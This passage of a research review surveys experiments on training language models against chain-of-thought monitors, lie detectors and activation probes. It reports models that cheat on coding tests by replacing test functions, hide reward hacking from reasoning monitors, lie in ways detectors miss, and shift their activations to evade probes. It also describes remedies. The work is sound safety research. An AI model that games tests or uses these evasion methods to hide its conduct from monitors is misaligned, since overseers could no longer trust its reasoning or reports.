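Only the first of OpenAI's two experiments took place in production training, and the model learned to hide its cheating only in the second. The second experiment used a less advanced model, tasks altered to allow a very simple hack, and a monitor that could not see the model's actions. The last difference matters most because edits to a test file are plainly visible, so a monitor that also read the actions would probably have caught nearly all of these cheats.

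Letting the monitor read the model's actions as well as its reasoning might not help for long with subtler hacks. Once training has removed the evidence from the reasoning, a monitor that reads both may do no better than one that reads only the actions. In the production run, that would have meant catching 60% of cheats instead of 95%.

Hiding is less likely under some realistic conditions. A difficult hack may require the model to write out its plan, and if the model rarely attempts a hack, training has few chances to produce a hidden version. So the experiment shows that obfuscation can happen when hiding is easy, but it doesn't estimate how often obfuscation happens in real training.

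The two phases recur in other models. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, basic programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. They first showed it examples of cheating so that it would try both cheating and honest solutions. When the reward included a monitor's verdict, cheating fell for about 400 updates and then returned in a form the monitor missed. Their monitor also couldn't see the code, so this replication shares the main weakness of the original.

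### Obfuscation without a penalty on the reasoning

Training only on a model's final output, the obvious alternative to training against its written reasoning, can still teach the model to keep signs of misbehavior out of that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, shows two ways this can happen.

Training a model to give safe-looking answers may also make its written reasoning look safe, for two reasons. First, the same weights write both, so the model may generalise and start making all its text look safe. Second, a language model bases each word on the words before it, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns more reward, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

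An earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), shows the effect in Qwen3-4B, another small open model. In one experiment, the model had to submit a number that a checking program would accept, and the program contained the expected answer. The researchers had altered that answer so that no honest calculation could match it, so the model could pass only by reading the answer from the file or changing the program. They then penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, whenever it appeared in the model's final output. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning as well, but the model kept reading the variable just as successfully.

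The model avoided the phrase mostly by writing "answer" instead, which disguised little. The researchers then replaced the word count with a second language model that penalised any explanation that mentioned reading the checking program. The first model's reasoning again became less open as training went on. It discussed the file freely at first, but later worked through the puzzle as if the file did not exist. In many explanations, it claimed that it could not see the code it had read in the same turn.

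This stronger penalty reduced the share of tasks passed from 93.8% to 82.6% after 10,000 attempts. One commenter took the drop as a hint that rewards that cause obfuscation may not be competitive. One of the note's authors replied that a run four times as long had recovered to 87% with even less open reasoning. The commenter's other objections are harder to answer: the cheat needed hardly any reasoning, cheating was the only way to succeed, and the penalty came close to a direct instruction to hide it.

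In a separate reply to another commenter, one of the researchers sets out a remedy for the second mechanism, which is easiest to see in the update rule. Write *g*(reasoning) and *g*(output) for the changes to the weights that would make the reasoning and the output of an attempt more likely. Ordinary training multiplies both by the whole reward:

change = (*r*(task) + *r*(penalty)) × (*g*(reasoning) + *g*(output))

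The penalty looks only at the output, but it also multiplies *g*(reasoning). The remedy removes that one term:

change = *r*(task) × *g*(reasoning) + (*r*(task) + *r*(penalty)) × *g*(output)

Training now rewards the reasoning only for solving the task. This does not address the first mechanism, because a change that affects the output can still alter the reasoning through the weights they share. The remedy is to use two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the answer. In the note's first test, which penalized a single word, separate models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. In the checking-program experiment, using separate models also made training take about 30% longer.

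The ICLR paper develops both remedies and calls them "reward targeting" and "mind and face". It reports a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that developers could get more monitorable reasoning without losing task performance, or better task performance without making the reasoning less monitorable.

A model's written reasoning can stop matching its behaviour even when training includes no penalty. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. The model was rewarded only for passing this grader, and it learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, often with correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative number. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. The same happened when they rewarded a model for translating theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, but checked only the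 grammar of the result. Both hacks are simple enough that the model did not need to reason about them in writing. The reward did not favour hiding the hacks, so the mismatch more likely arose because the reward did not depend on the reasoning matching the answer.

### Hidden cheating on tasks the model never practised

If obfuscation stayed within the tasks that taught it, developers could confine risky training to a few subjects and trust the monitor elsewhere. Another team tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with some leaked information that the model's instructions told it to ignore and the reward encouraged it to use:

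- grader scores that marked a wrong answer as the right one
- a mistaken belief held by the user, where agreeing paid off
- a few test cases that a faulty program happened to pass
- a benefit to the user for choosing a morally corrupt option

In each run, the team trained on three of the four sets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested on the fourth. They also tested on a fifth set, never used in training, in which a user holds a dangerous medical belief. A language model penalised any mention of the leaked information in the reasoning or the summary that followed. The team repeated the runs with four random starting points.

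Models trained with a penalty on their reasoning used the leaked information almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of this use. They kept using it on the unseen tasks, where the monitor's detection rate stayed near zero. A penalty on the summary alone had a similar effect. In one medical example, the model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns and settled on the user's preferred treatment, essential oils. In other attempts, the model filled its reasoning with irrelevant remarks about the wording of the question, or discussed the question normally and gave the rewarded answer without mentioning the leak.

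The graphs showing this transfer come from the clearest of four runs, so they establish that it can happen but are weaker evidence of how often it does. To check whether the models had only learned to react to the special tags around the leaked information, the team also wrote the leak into the question as ordinary prose. The hiding then carried over more weakly. For the larger model, it appeared when the unseen task was choosing code or using leaked scores, but not when the task was agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. As in the other experiments, the models could use the leak without any written reasoning.

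### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

All these failures have something in common: the reasoning stops carrying information about what the model will do. Anwar and colleagues therefore tried rewarding that information directly. For each task *x*, the model makes *n* attempts, each with its own reasoning *z* and output *o*. Attempt *i* earns

log P(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log [ (1/*n*) Σₖ P(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*) ]

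divided by the length of the output. The first term measures how likely the model is to produce this output after its own reasoning. The second measures how likely the same output is, on average, after the reasoning from all *n* attempts. The difference is an estimate of mutual information, the amount that the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the task already reveals.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other seven. The average is about 0.14, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.14), or about 1.7. If the output is equally likely after all eight, the reward is zero. A coding model that writes the same bland plan every time, whether or not it then cheats, therefore gets no reward from this term. The calculation does not require a monitor or labels for cheating.

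Adding this reward to training that also included a monitor's verdict made the model unlearn its cheating on the programming problems and prevented cheating from emerging on the mathematics problems. On the Lean task, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

A weakness of the information reward is that reasoning in a private code would also score well, because the model itself does the predicting. Anwar and colleagues looked for this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its written reasoning, did them internally and got about 60% of the answers right. They also did five runs with the information reward. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it partly fooled the monitor and earned some of the information reward, in part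 by writing down mistakes that it then ignored. In the last, it used heavily encoded reasoning, which earned a very high information reward but ruined its answers. Encoding may harm stronger models' answers less. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that models can learn such codes from penalties on their reasoning and extend them to new cases.

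In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the same idea can repair a model that has already been damaged. They used the information reward in a separate stage of training, with no reward for solving tasks or satisfying a monitor. They concentrated on the least informative reasoning and added a constraint that discourages changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. The constraint also discourages a private code, because the model would have to give old words new meanings.

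They tried it on three models with degraded reasoning. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to hide cheating on the programming problems. The results on 192 new problems were:

| | Before repair | After repair | After repair without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
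| Cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other solutions it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

Most of the gain came from the model cheating less, and a smaller part came from it reasoning more openly about the cheats that remained. To find out why it cheated less, the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original model and let the original write the code. The original model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 12% using its own reasoning. It already had the ability to write correct programs, and better reasoning was enough for it to use that ability.

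The second model had learned to conceal product defects from customers. Following a recipe by Reilly Haskins and colleagues, the researchers had trained it on documents describing a monitor that would shut the model down if it caught reasoning about concealing defects. The model began to disguise this reasoning even though it had never lost reward for it. Repair reduced its false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of false denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

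The third had lost detail because training rewarded short reasoning. Repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions like those used in training, 42% on a broader set of questions, and 24% on competition mathematics. Another language model scored monitorability.

Anwar and colleagues say the method recovers most or all of the loss, which is generous. The monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheats, which makes it a poor safeguard, and on two of the three question sets the shortened reasoning regained less than half of what it had lost. They also haven't tested whether the improvement survives renewed training against a monitor. Still, the results are evidence that training aimed at the reasoning doesn't have to corrupt it. The effect depends heavily on what the reward measures, and this reward gives an attempt no credit for escaping a particular monitor.

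### What can be inferred about a single edit

None of these experiments includes a model that was edited once and then left unchanged, so any contrast with a single edit is an inference. The experiments compare kinds of continued training, and the repair method is also continued training, with 3,000 updates for the programming model.

The inference is fairly strong for the kind of hiding Baker and colleagues produced, because that hiding built up over many training updates, which a single edit does not involve.

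Their filtering test comes closest to a one-off use of the monitor, since it did not change the model's weights. The model that had never trained against the monitor remained easy to filter. But filtering also selects for cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose a model cheats in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor catches 95% of the cheating and never flags honest work. Then 45 cheating attempts and 100 honest ones get through, so undetected cheating makes up 31% of the accepted attempts. Developers who try many edits and keep the one with the cleanest report would be filtering models in the same way.

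The other experiments are less reassuring because the reasoning became misleading even though the models were not rewarded for satisfying a monitor of it. A penalty on outputs, a flawed grader, or a set of documents about monitoring was enough to cause this. If developers edit the coding model once and then return to ordinary training, the monitor could still become unreliable.

An edit might also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a pattern linked to desperation in their model, it cheated more, sometimes with no sign of this in its reasoning. An edit meant to reduce cheating could similarly suppress mentions of cheating more than cheating itself.

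A direct test would start with one model that cheats openly. Researchers would edit one copy once, then train another against the monitor until it cheated as often as the edited copy on tests that neither could alter. They would then compare how many of the remaining cheats the monitor caught in each copy. If it caught far more in the edited copy, that would be evidence that the single edit had avoided the obfuscation caused by training.

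## Experiments that used a probe's score as a reward or a label

The models in the last section could stop writing about cheating and still cheat, but any cheating depended on their activations. Training against a probe might therefore be safer than training against a chain-of-thought monitor, as long as the pattern the probe detects helps produce the behaviour.

### How a probe's score reaches the weights

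In these experiments, a probe scores a finished response and the score affects which responses training makes more likely. When a model writes several responses to the same task, the update to its weights is roughly

change = η Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) *g*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, *r̄* is the average reward in the group, η is the step size, and *g*ᵢ is the change that would make response *i* more likely. The probe's score enters only as part of the number *r*ᵢ. Training never computes how to shift the activations so that the same response would score lower. Researchers can add that computation by passing a gradient through the probe, but Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that the original probe stays largely reliable when they leave it out.

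Using a probe's score as a reward is close to common practice. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* pointed out that reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, are often little more than a probe on a language model's last layer.

Even when no gradient passes through the probe, a model can learn to get low scores for bad behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. In semantic evasion, the model writes responses that the probe would have misjudged even before training. In representation evasion, training changes the model's activations so that text that used to trigger the probe no longer does. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner found in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) that models can learn to change their activations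 without a gradient through the monitor, but did not succeed against monitors that pool signals from the whole response.

Some researchers run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the response and the probe scores the copy's activations, so a given text always gets the same score, even as the trained model changes. This removes any reward for representation evasion, but semantic evasion is still possible.

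### Labelling training data with a lie detector

Developers often train chatbots towards whichever of two answers labellers prefer. Labellers who don't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a lie detector could fix this. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie unless told it is one, and that expensive labellers always recognise lies. The detector's output determines which answers the expensive labellers check.

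Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant is part of a phone app that mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive answer denies it.

The detector was a simple probe on the middle layer of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, fitted on 5% of the examples. For the other 95%, Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers' choices by assigning a value of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a detected lie and 2 to an undetected lie. The answer with the higher value was chosen more often, so an undetected lie was chosen over a truthful answer about 73% of the time.

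Suppose the detector catches a share *t* of lies. A model that lies without knowing which lies the detector will catch earns on average

−*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying indiscriminately has a higher expected reward only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. If a model keeps lying when the detector catches more than that, it has probably learned which lies the detector misses.

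For reinforcement learning, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model to predict the simulated preferences. The chatbot then wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those the reward model scored highest. With detectors that caught more than 90% of lies, the chatbot became mostly honest. With detectors that caught less than about 70%, it lied in over 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. In one run, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, so lying without regard to the detector would have earned a reward of only about 0.3, yet 93% of the trained chatbot's answers were lies.

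The amount of exploration made a large difference. Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers instead of answers it writes itself. With the same labels, the share of deceptive answers stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. It rose gradually as the detector got worse, as did the share of labels that favoured lies. The DPO model seems to have copied the general mix of preferences without learning what the detector missed. It had only one pair of answers per question, while the reinforcement learning model could compare eight of its own.

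A penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped. The reinforcement learning runs maximised

*R* − β*D*

where *R* is the reward model's score and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought deception close to zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the lowest setting, every answer followed the same stock template. β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. This protection works only if the starting model is fairly honest, as this one was.

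The evasion was incomplete. Many of the lies scored just below the threshold that Cundy and Gleave used for labelling but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers as lies.

The 90% figure may not carry over to stronger systems. When Cundy and Gleave used a more accurate reward model, the chatbot needed a better detector to become honest, probably because the reward model had learned more about which lies the detector missed. In a preliminary variant, they penalised every flagged answer without having an expensive labeller check it. Deception then rose again at the highest detection rates. At those rates the detector also flagged many truthful answers, which may have given the reward model more information about how the detector worked. All of these results come from one dataset, and the detector was fitted on examples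 of the same kind as those it later labelled.

### Rewarding a model for correcting its false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking facts is expensive because a person or a capable model has to search for each claim. They estimated that computing the rewards for 300 training updates would have cost about $344,000 using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Computing them with probes cost about $3,800.

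They started from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and fitted four probes to Gemini's verdicts on its answers. The procedure had four steps:

1. One probe found each factual claim in the model's answer.
2. Another estimated how likely the claim was to be false.
3. If that estimate was high, the model had to decide in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and write the new wording.
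4. One of two further probes graded the result, depending on whether it was a retraction or a correction.

During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The reward was

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

and the original model judged the first two terms from the text. Because the terms are multiplied, a meaningless response that fooled the probe would earn almost nothing.

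After 360 updates, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when the probes ran alongside it. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself, while 35 came from inserting corrections as it wrote, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections directly. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections already gives 24.9 of those 35 points. The 10 points matter most for a comparison with an edited model because they measure how much training changed what the model says unaided.

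The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so this improvement did not come from making fewer claims. When Gemini compared pairs of answers that were not labeled by model, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the grading probes still worked on the model they had helped to train. They had the model write 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose the best. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. This check used only one training run. The probe that flags false claims still worked on the trained model, although its score was never part of the reward. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false claims.

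Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the probes. If the probes learned some of Gemini's mistakes, the evaluation could repeat them. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Goodfire's researchers conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but accept that this could change with more optimisation. They call the result "only a first data point". They attribute much of it to running the probes on a frozen copy of the model, since training could not then reward the model for shifting its activations, and link this to an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, about not fighting the training process. But the frozen copy cannot be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model's activations,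 and their chatbot still learned to lie in ways the detector missed.

### Penalising reward hacking during training

Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model as it changed during training, so training could reward both kinds of evasion. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, on three tasks and repeated each experiment ten times. In the main task, which resembled this report's running example, the model solved programming problems but could replace the function that ran the tests with one of its own. Passing the tests earned 3 points and valid code earned 0.5. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs.

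#### Why the first probes failed

Wong and colleagues' early probes averaged the activations over the whole response or read only the last word. These were so sensitive to length that they became unreliable as responses grew longer during training. Probes that scored each word separately were poor at combining evidence across a long response. The researchers therefore used a probe that learns which parts of a response to weigh most heavily.

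This probe was fitted on general examples of deception, which included no cheating on the programming task. On that task it had an AUROC of 0.84, and at the chosen threshold it flagged 51% of cheating responses and about 10% of other responses. With a 3-point penalty for each flagged response, most training runs still ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

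To find out how the models were evading the probe, Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the trained model and the original one:

drift = probe score on the trained model − probe score on the original model

Because the text was identical, a negative value means that changes in the activations lowered the score. The models first learned cheats that the probe already missed. The drift came later, when cheating was already common, and averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who checked only the finished model would have missed this order and might have concluded that the models had to disguise their activations before they could cheat.

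Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift the activations. They contrast this with work by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained models against deception probes and got either honesty or obfuscation, but did not find this effect.

Drift also occurred in a run where the model never learned to cheat. The probe in that run was very sensitive and initially flagged about 60% of the model's responses. Every flag was a false alarm that reduced the model's reward. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost nothing and the drift had reached about −0.2. Training had made honest responses score as more honest on the probe, which is harmless in itself but could make the probe's later readings harder to trust.

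#### Errors that a model can learn

The probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty. Wong and colleagues showed this with artificial monitors that started from the correct labels and flipped some of them at random. Suppose such a monitor is right 90% of the time. A cheat that passes the tests earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When cheating usually took off, an honest attempt passed about 35% of the time, so it earned

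0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. With the artificial monitors, honesty earns more reward, and the model can't improve its odds of avoiding detection by changing how it cheats, because the errors are random. The real monitors' errors followed a pattern that the model could learn during training.

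The same was true of language models used as judges. Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones were more robust during it. Models trained against GLM 5.1, the most robust judge, solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Cheating responses that got past the Qwen judge were more likely to come with explanations that made them look legitimate.

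Learning to evade one judge also helped models evade others. In three of the runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A detector kept out of training may therefore still become less accurate, especially if it makes similar mistakes to the one used in training.

The damage to probes was more local. The probe read layer 22 of the model's 36, and the drift appeared there and at layer 18. A probe at layer 9 showed no drift, and probes at two later layers gave slightly higher scores than before. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* had guessed that evasion learned through rewards would generalise to more probes than evasion learned through gradients. Wong and colleagues did not make that comparison, but their results suggest that a probe elsewhere in the same model can still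 work.

#### Probes fitted on the model's own cheats

Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe on cheating responses from three earlier runs of the same task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.983 and greatly reduced cheating. When they repeated those three runs exactly, with the training examples in the same order, the model never learned to cheat and showed no drift. In seven runs with a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but drift reached −0.32.

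A well-matched probe can change a model's behaviour while becoming less reliable as a monitor. To avoid drift altogether, the researchers needed data from the run they were about to repeat. This would be impractical for most developers, who would have to let a model learn to cheat, collect its responses, and then repeat the expensive run.

#### Which interventions reduced cheating

Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating more but also caused more drift. Small, rare penalties put little pressure on the model to evade the probe, and cheating continued. The most severe penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and grew with the probe's score. In 40% of the runs that used it, the model stopped solving problems and produced useless responses that the probe did not flag.

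Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which removes flagged responses from the update instead of penalising them. This sets a flagged response's term to zero in the formula at the start of this section. Screening with probes prevented drift completely, but models could still learn cheats that the probes missed.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every successful cheat, the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The screen had let through responses in which the model replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These responses earned full reward, and nothing penalized replacing the tests, so the model did it more often.

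Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the standard set, and cheating started about 70 updates later. A model that often solves problems honestly gets more reward for honest solutions and has less to gain from a loophole.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, it wrote short biographies for a reward that gave too much weight to the number of facts, which encouraged it to invent them. The improved versions used lower thresholds and easier problems. Those with probes also added screening, and those with judges used a more capable model. The table shows the change in the rate of reward hacking relative to training without a monitor.

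| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 percentage points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 percentage points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 percentage points |

On the medical questions, both improved monitors brought the rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did so even though it was weak, with an AUROC of 0.65 and false alarms on 48% of acceptable answers. Such a probe is usable for screening because a false alarm wastes a training example but doesn't penalize the model for a good answer. The biography probe failed mainly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged as the model trained, compared with 68% of the hallucinations in the probe's own training data.

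### What separates honesty from evasion

The clearest difference between these experiments is how well the probe detects the bad behaviour the model produces during training. Cundy and Gleave trained honest chatbots using detectors that caught over 90% of lies, and Wong and colleagues did much better with a probe fitted on the relevant kind of cheating. This may also explain why Jiang and colleagues, whose experiments appear in the first section, had more success using an activation probe as a penalty. They fitted the probe on attempts at the same kind of task, and it was much more accurate than the general deception probe.

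A model also needs an honest way to earn reward. Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that training tends to take the easiest path to reward, so a probe can be breakable as long as breaking it is harder than behaving well. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, behaving well was easy because a model that didn't know the right answer could still earn reward by retracting the claim. Wong and colleagues' model had no similar option on programming problems it couldn't solve.

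The amount of search during training also affects evasion. Reinforcement learning searches more widely than training on fixed answers, and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model lets it search further. Wong and colleagues set that penalty at 0.001, while Cundy and Gleave normally used 0.1 and saw widespread evasion below 0.05 when their detector was mediocre. These values are only roughly comparable because the rewards and training methods differ, but the weaker penalty may have contributed to the evasion in Wong and colleagues' runs. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models now tend to use very low values.

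Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model makes the probe more likely to work on the trained model afterwards, as it did for Prasad and colleagues. This does not protect against semantic evasion, which models learned first in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment is the most relevant to single edits because they used the detector only once, to label a fixed set of answers before preference training began. They never used its results on the trained chatbot to change the chatbot again. The chatbot still learned to evade the detector, because the reward model trained on those labels had learned the detector's mistakes and then scored about 150,000 new answers. Developers who edit a model once could recreate this problem if they also used the detector to label data for later training. To avoid it, they would have to keep the detector and anything trained on its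 labels out of any training after the edit.

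## Experiments that passed gradients through a probe

In the last section's reinforcement learning experiments, a probe's score affected training only as a reward for finished responses. Researchers can also calculate how to change the activations so that the same response would score lower. A probe is a simple formula applied to activations, which the network computes from its weights, so an algorithm can trace the score back to every weight that influenced it. Researchers call this passing gradients through the probe. A gradient is the set of small changes to the weights that would raise a quantity fastest.

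Passing gradients through a probe gives training a much more direct way to defeat the probe. Some researchers want to use this method because it also lets training directly change what the model computes before it writes anything.

### How one penalty changes both text and activations

Fel and colleagues separate the two effects mathematically. Suppose a model answers a prompt *x* with a response *y*, made up of tokens (words or parts of words) numbered *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probe gives token *t* the score *s*ₜ, and the penalty is

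*C* = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(*s*ₜ) ]

Here ρ is a function that turns a score into a cost of zero or more. The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, can give later tokens less weight, and E is the average over prompts and the responses the model writes to them. Training then moves the weights in the direction that reduces *C*, which is the opposite of its gradient:

∇*C* = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(*s*ₜ) ∇log π(*y* | *x*) ] + E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(*s*ₜ) ∇*s*ₜ ]

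The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's weights, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* in answer to *x*, and ρ′ is the slope of ρ.

The first term changes which responses the model produces, by making heavily penalized ones less likely. Only this term remains when developers use the score as an ordinary reward. The second term adjusts the weights so that the same response produces activations that the probe scores lower. Developers can remove it by treating the score as a constant when they compute the update, which is called detaching the score. Training then no longer directly optimizes the score, but the activations still change because every update changes weights that help to produce them. Wong and colleagues saw drift without any gradient through their probe.

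For a linear probe, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, the quickest way to lower the score is to move the activations *h* opposite to *w*. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and the probe flags anything above zero. If training shifts the activations enough to lower every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the probe flags almost nothing. The model may still write the same harmful text. Its activations still separate harmful from harmless tokens just as clearly, so refitting the constant *b* makes the probe work again.

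A uniform shift like this doesn't affect a probe's AUROC, because harmful responses still rank above harmless ones. A drop in AUROC therefore indicates more than a uniform shift.

The second term can also improve behaviour. The model's later layers compute the next word from the activations that the probe reads, so changing those activations can change what the model writes.

### A small test on toxic text

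Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training, both with and without passing gradients through a probe. The linear probe detected toxic responses from the model's activations at layer 20.

In the supervised version, the model learned to imitate 10,000 toxic online comments. The researchers added the probe's estimate *p* of the probability of toxicity to the usual training loss:

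loss = prediction error + λ*p*

They set λ to 1 and passed gradients through a frozen probe. Developers might want this if they had to train a model on unfiltered social media text but didn't want it to pick up the text's tone.

In the preference version, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe chose the least and most toxic. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, the method Cundy and Gleave used, so no gradient passed through the probe. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also had an ordinary text classifier choose the pairs. The untrained model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of test prompts. The last three columns show the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes kept out of training, and of probes refitted afterwards.

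| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, with one or ten probes | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

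The supervised penalty had very little effect. The difference between 38% and 35% is three responses out of 100. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but refitting them restored their accuracy.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that gradients let the supervised model evade the probe directly, while preference training encouraged the model to keep toxic and harmless responses distinct internally. A simpler explanation for the second result, based on the two-term formula, is that preference training had no term that lowered the probe's score on a fixed text. Neither explanation accounts for the poor readability of the model trained on the text classifier's choices. Each condition had only one run, and the researchers describe the results as noisy, so that gap could be due to chance.

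The experiment also can't isolate the effect of passing gradients through the probe, because the supervised model was learning to imitate toxic comments while the other models were learning to avoid toxicity.

### Frozen probes and probes that follow the model

In a larger set of experiments, Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, made probes the only signal for better behaviour. For harmfulness they used Mistral 7B, which its developers had not trained to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the habit of refusing. At each of 50 updates, the model answered a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, and a probe at layer 19 scored every token. The cost of a token was

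max(0, 1 + *s*)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower, so training stopped pushing on tokens that the probe placed safely on the harmless side. A second penalty discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe: freezing it, continuing to fit it on the changed model's activations after every update, and replacing it after every update with a new one fitted from scratch. They also tried replacing the single linear probe with 16 nonlinear ones, counting a token as harmful if any of the 16 flagged it. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' answers to 40 new harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

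| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Fitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. This was largely because of the shift described above, in which activations for harmful and harmless text moved together until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. On Llama, the harmful examples crossed that boundary within the first five updates.

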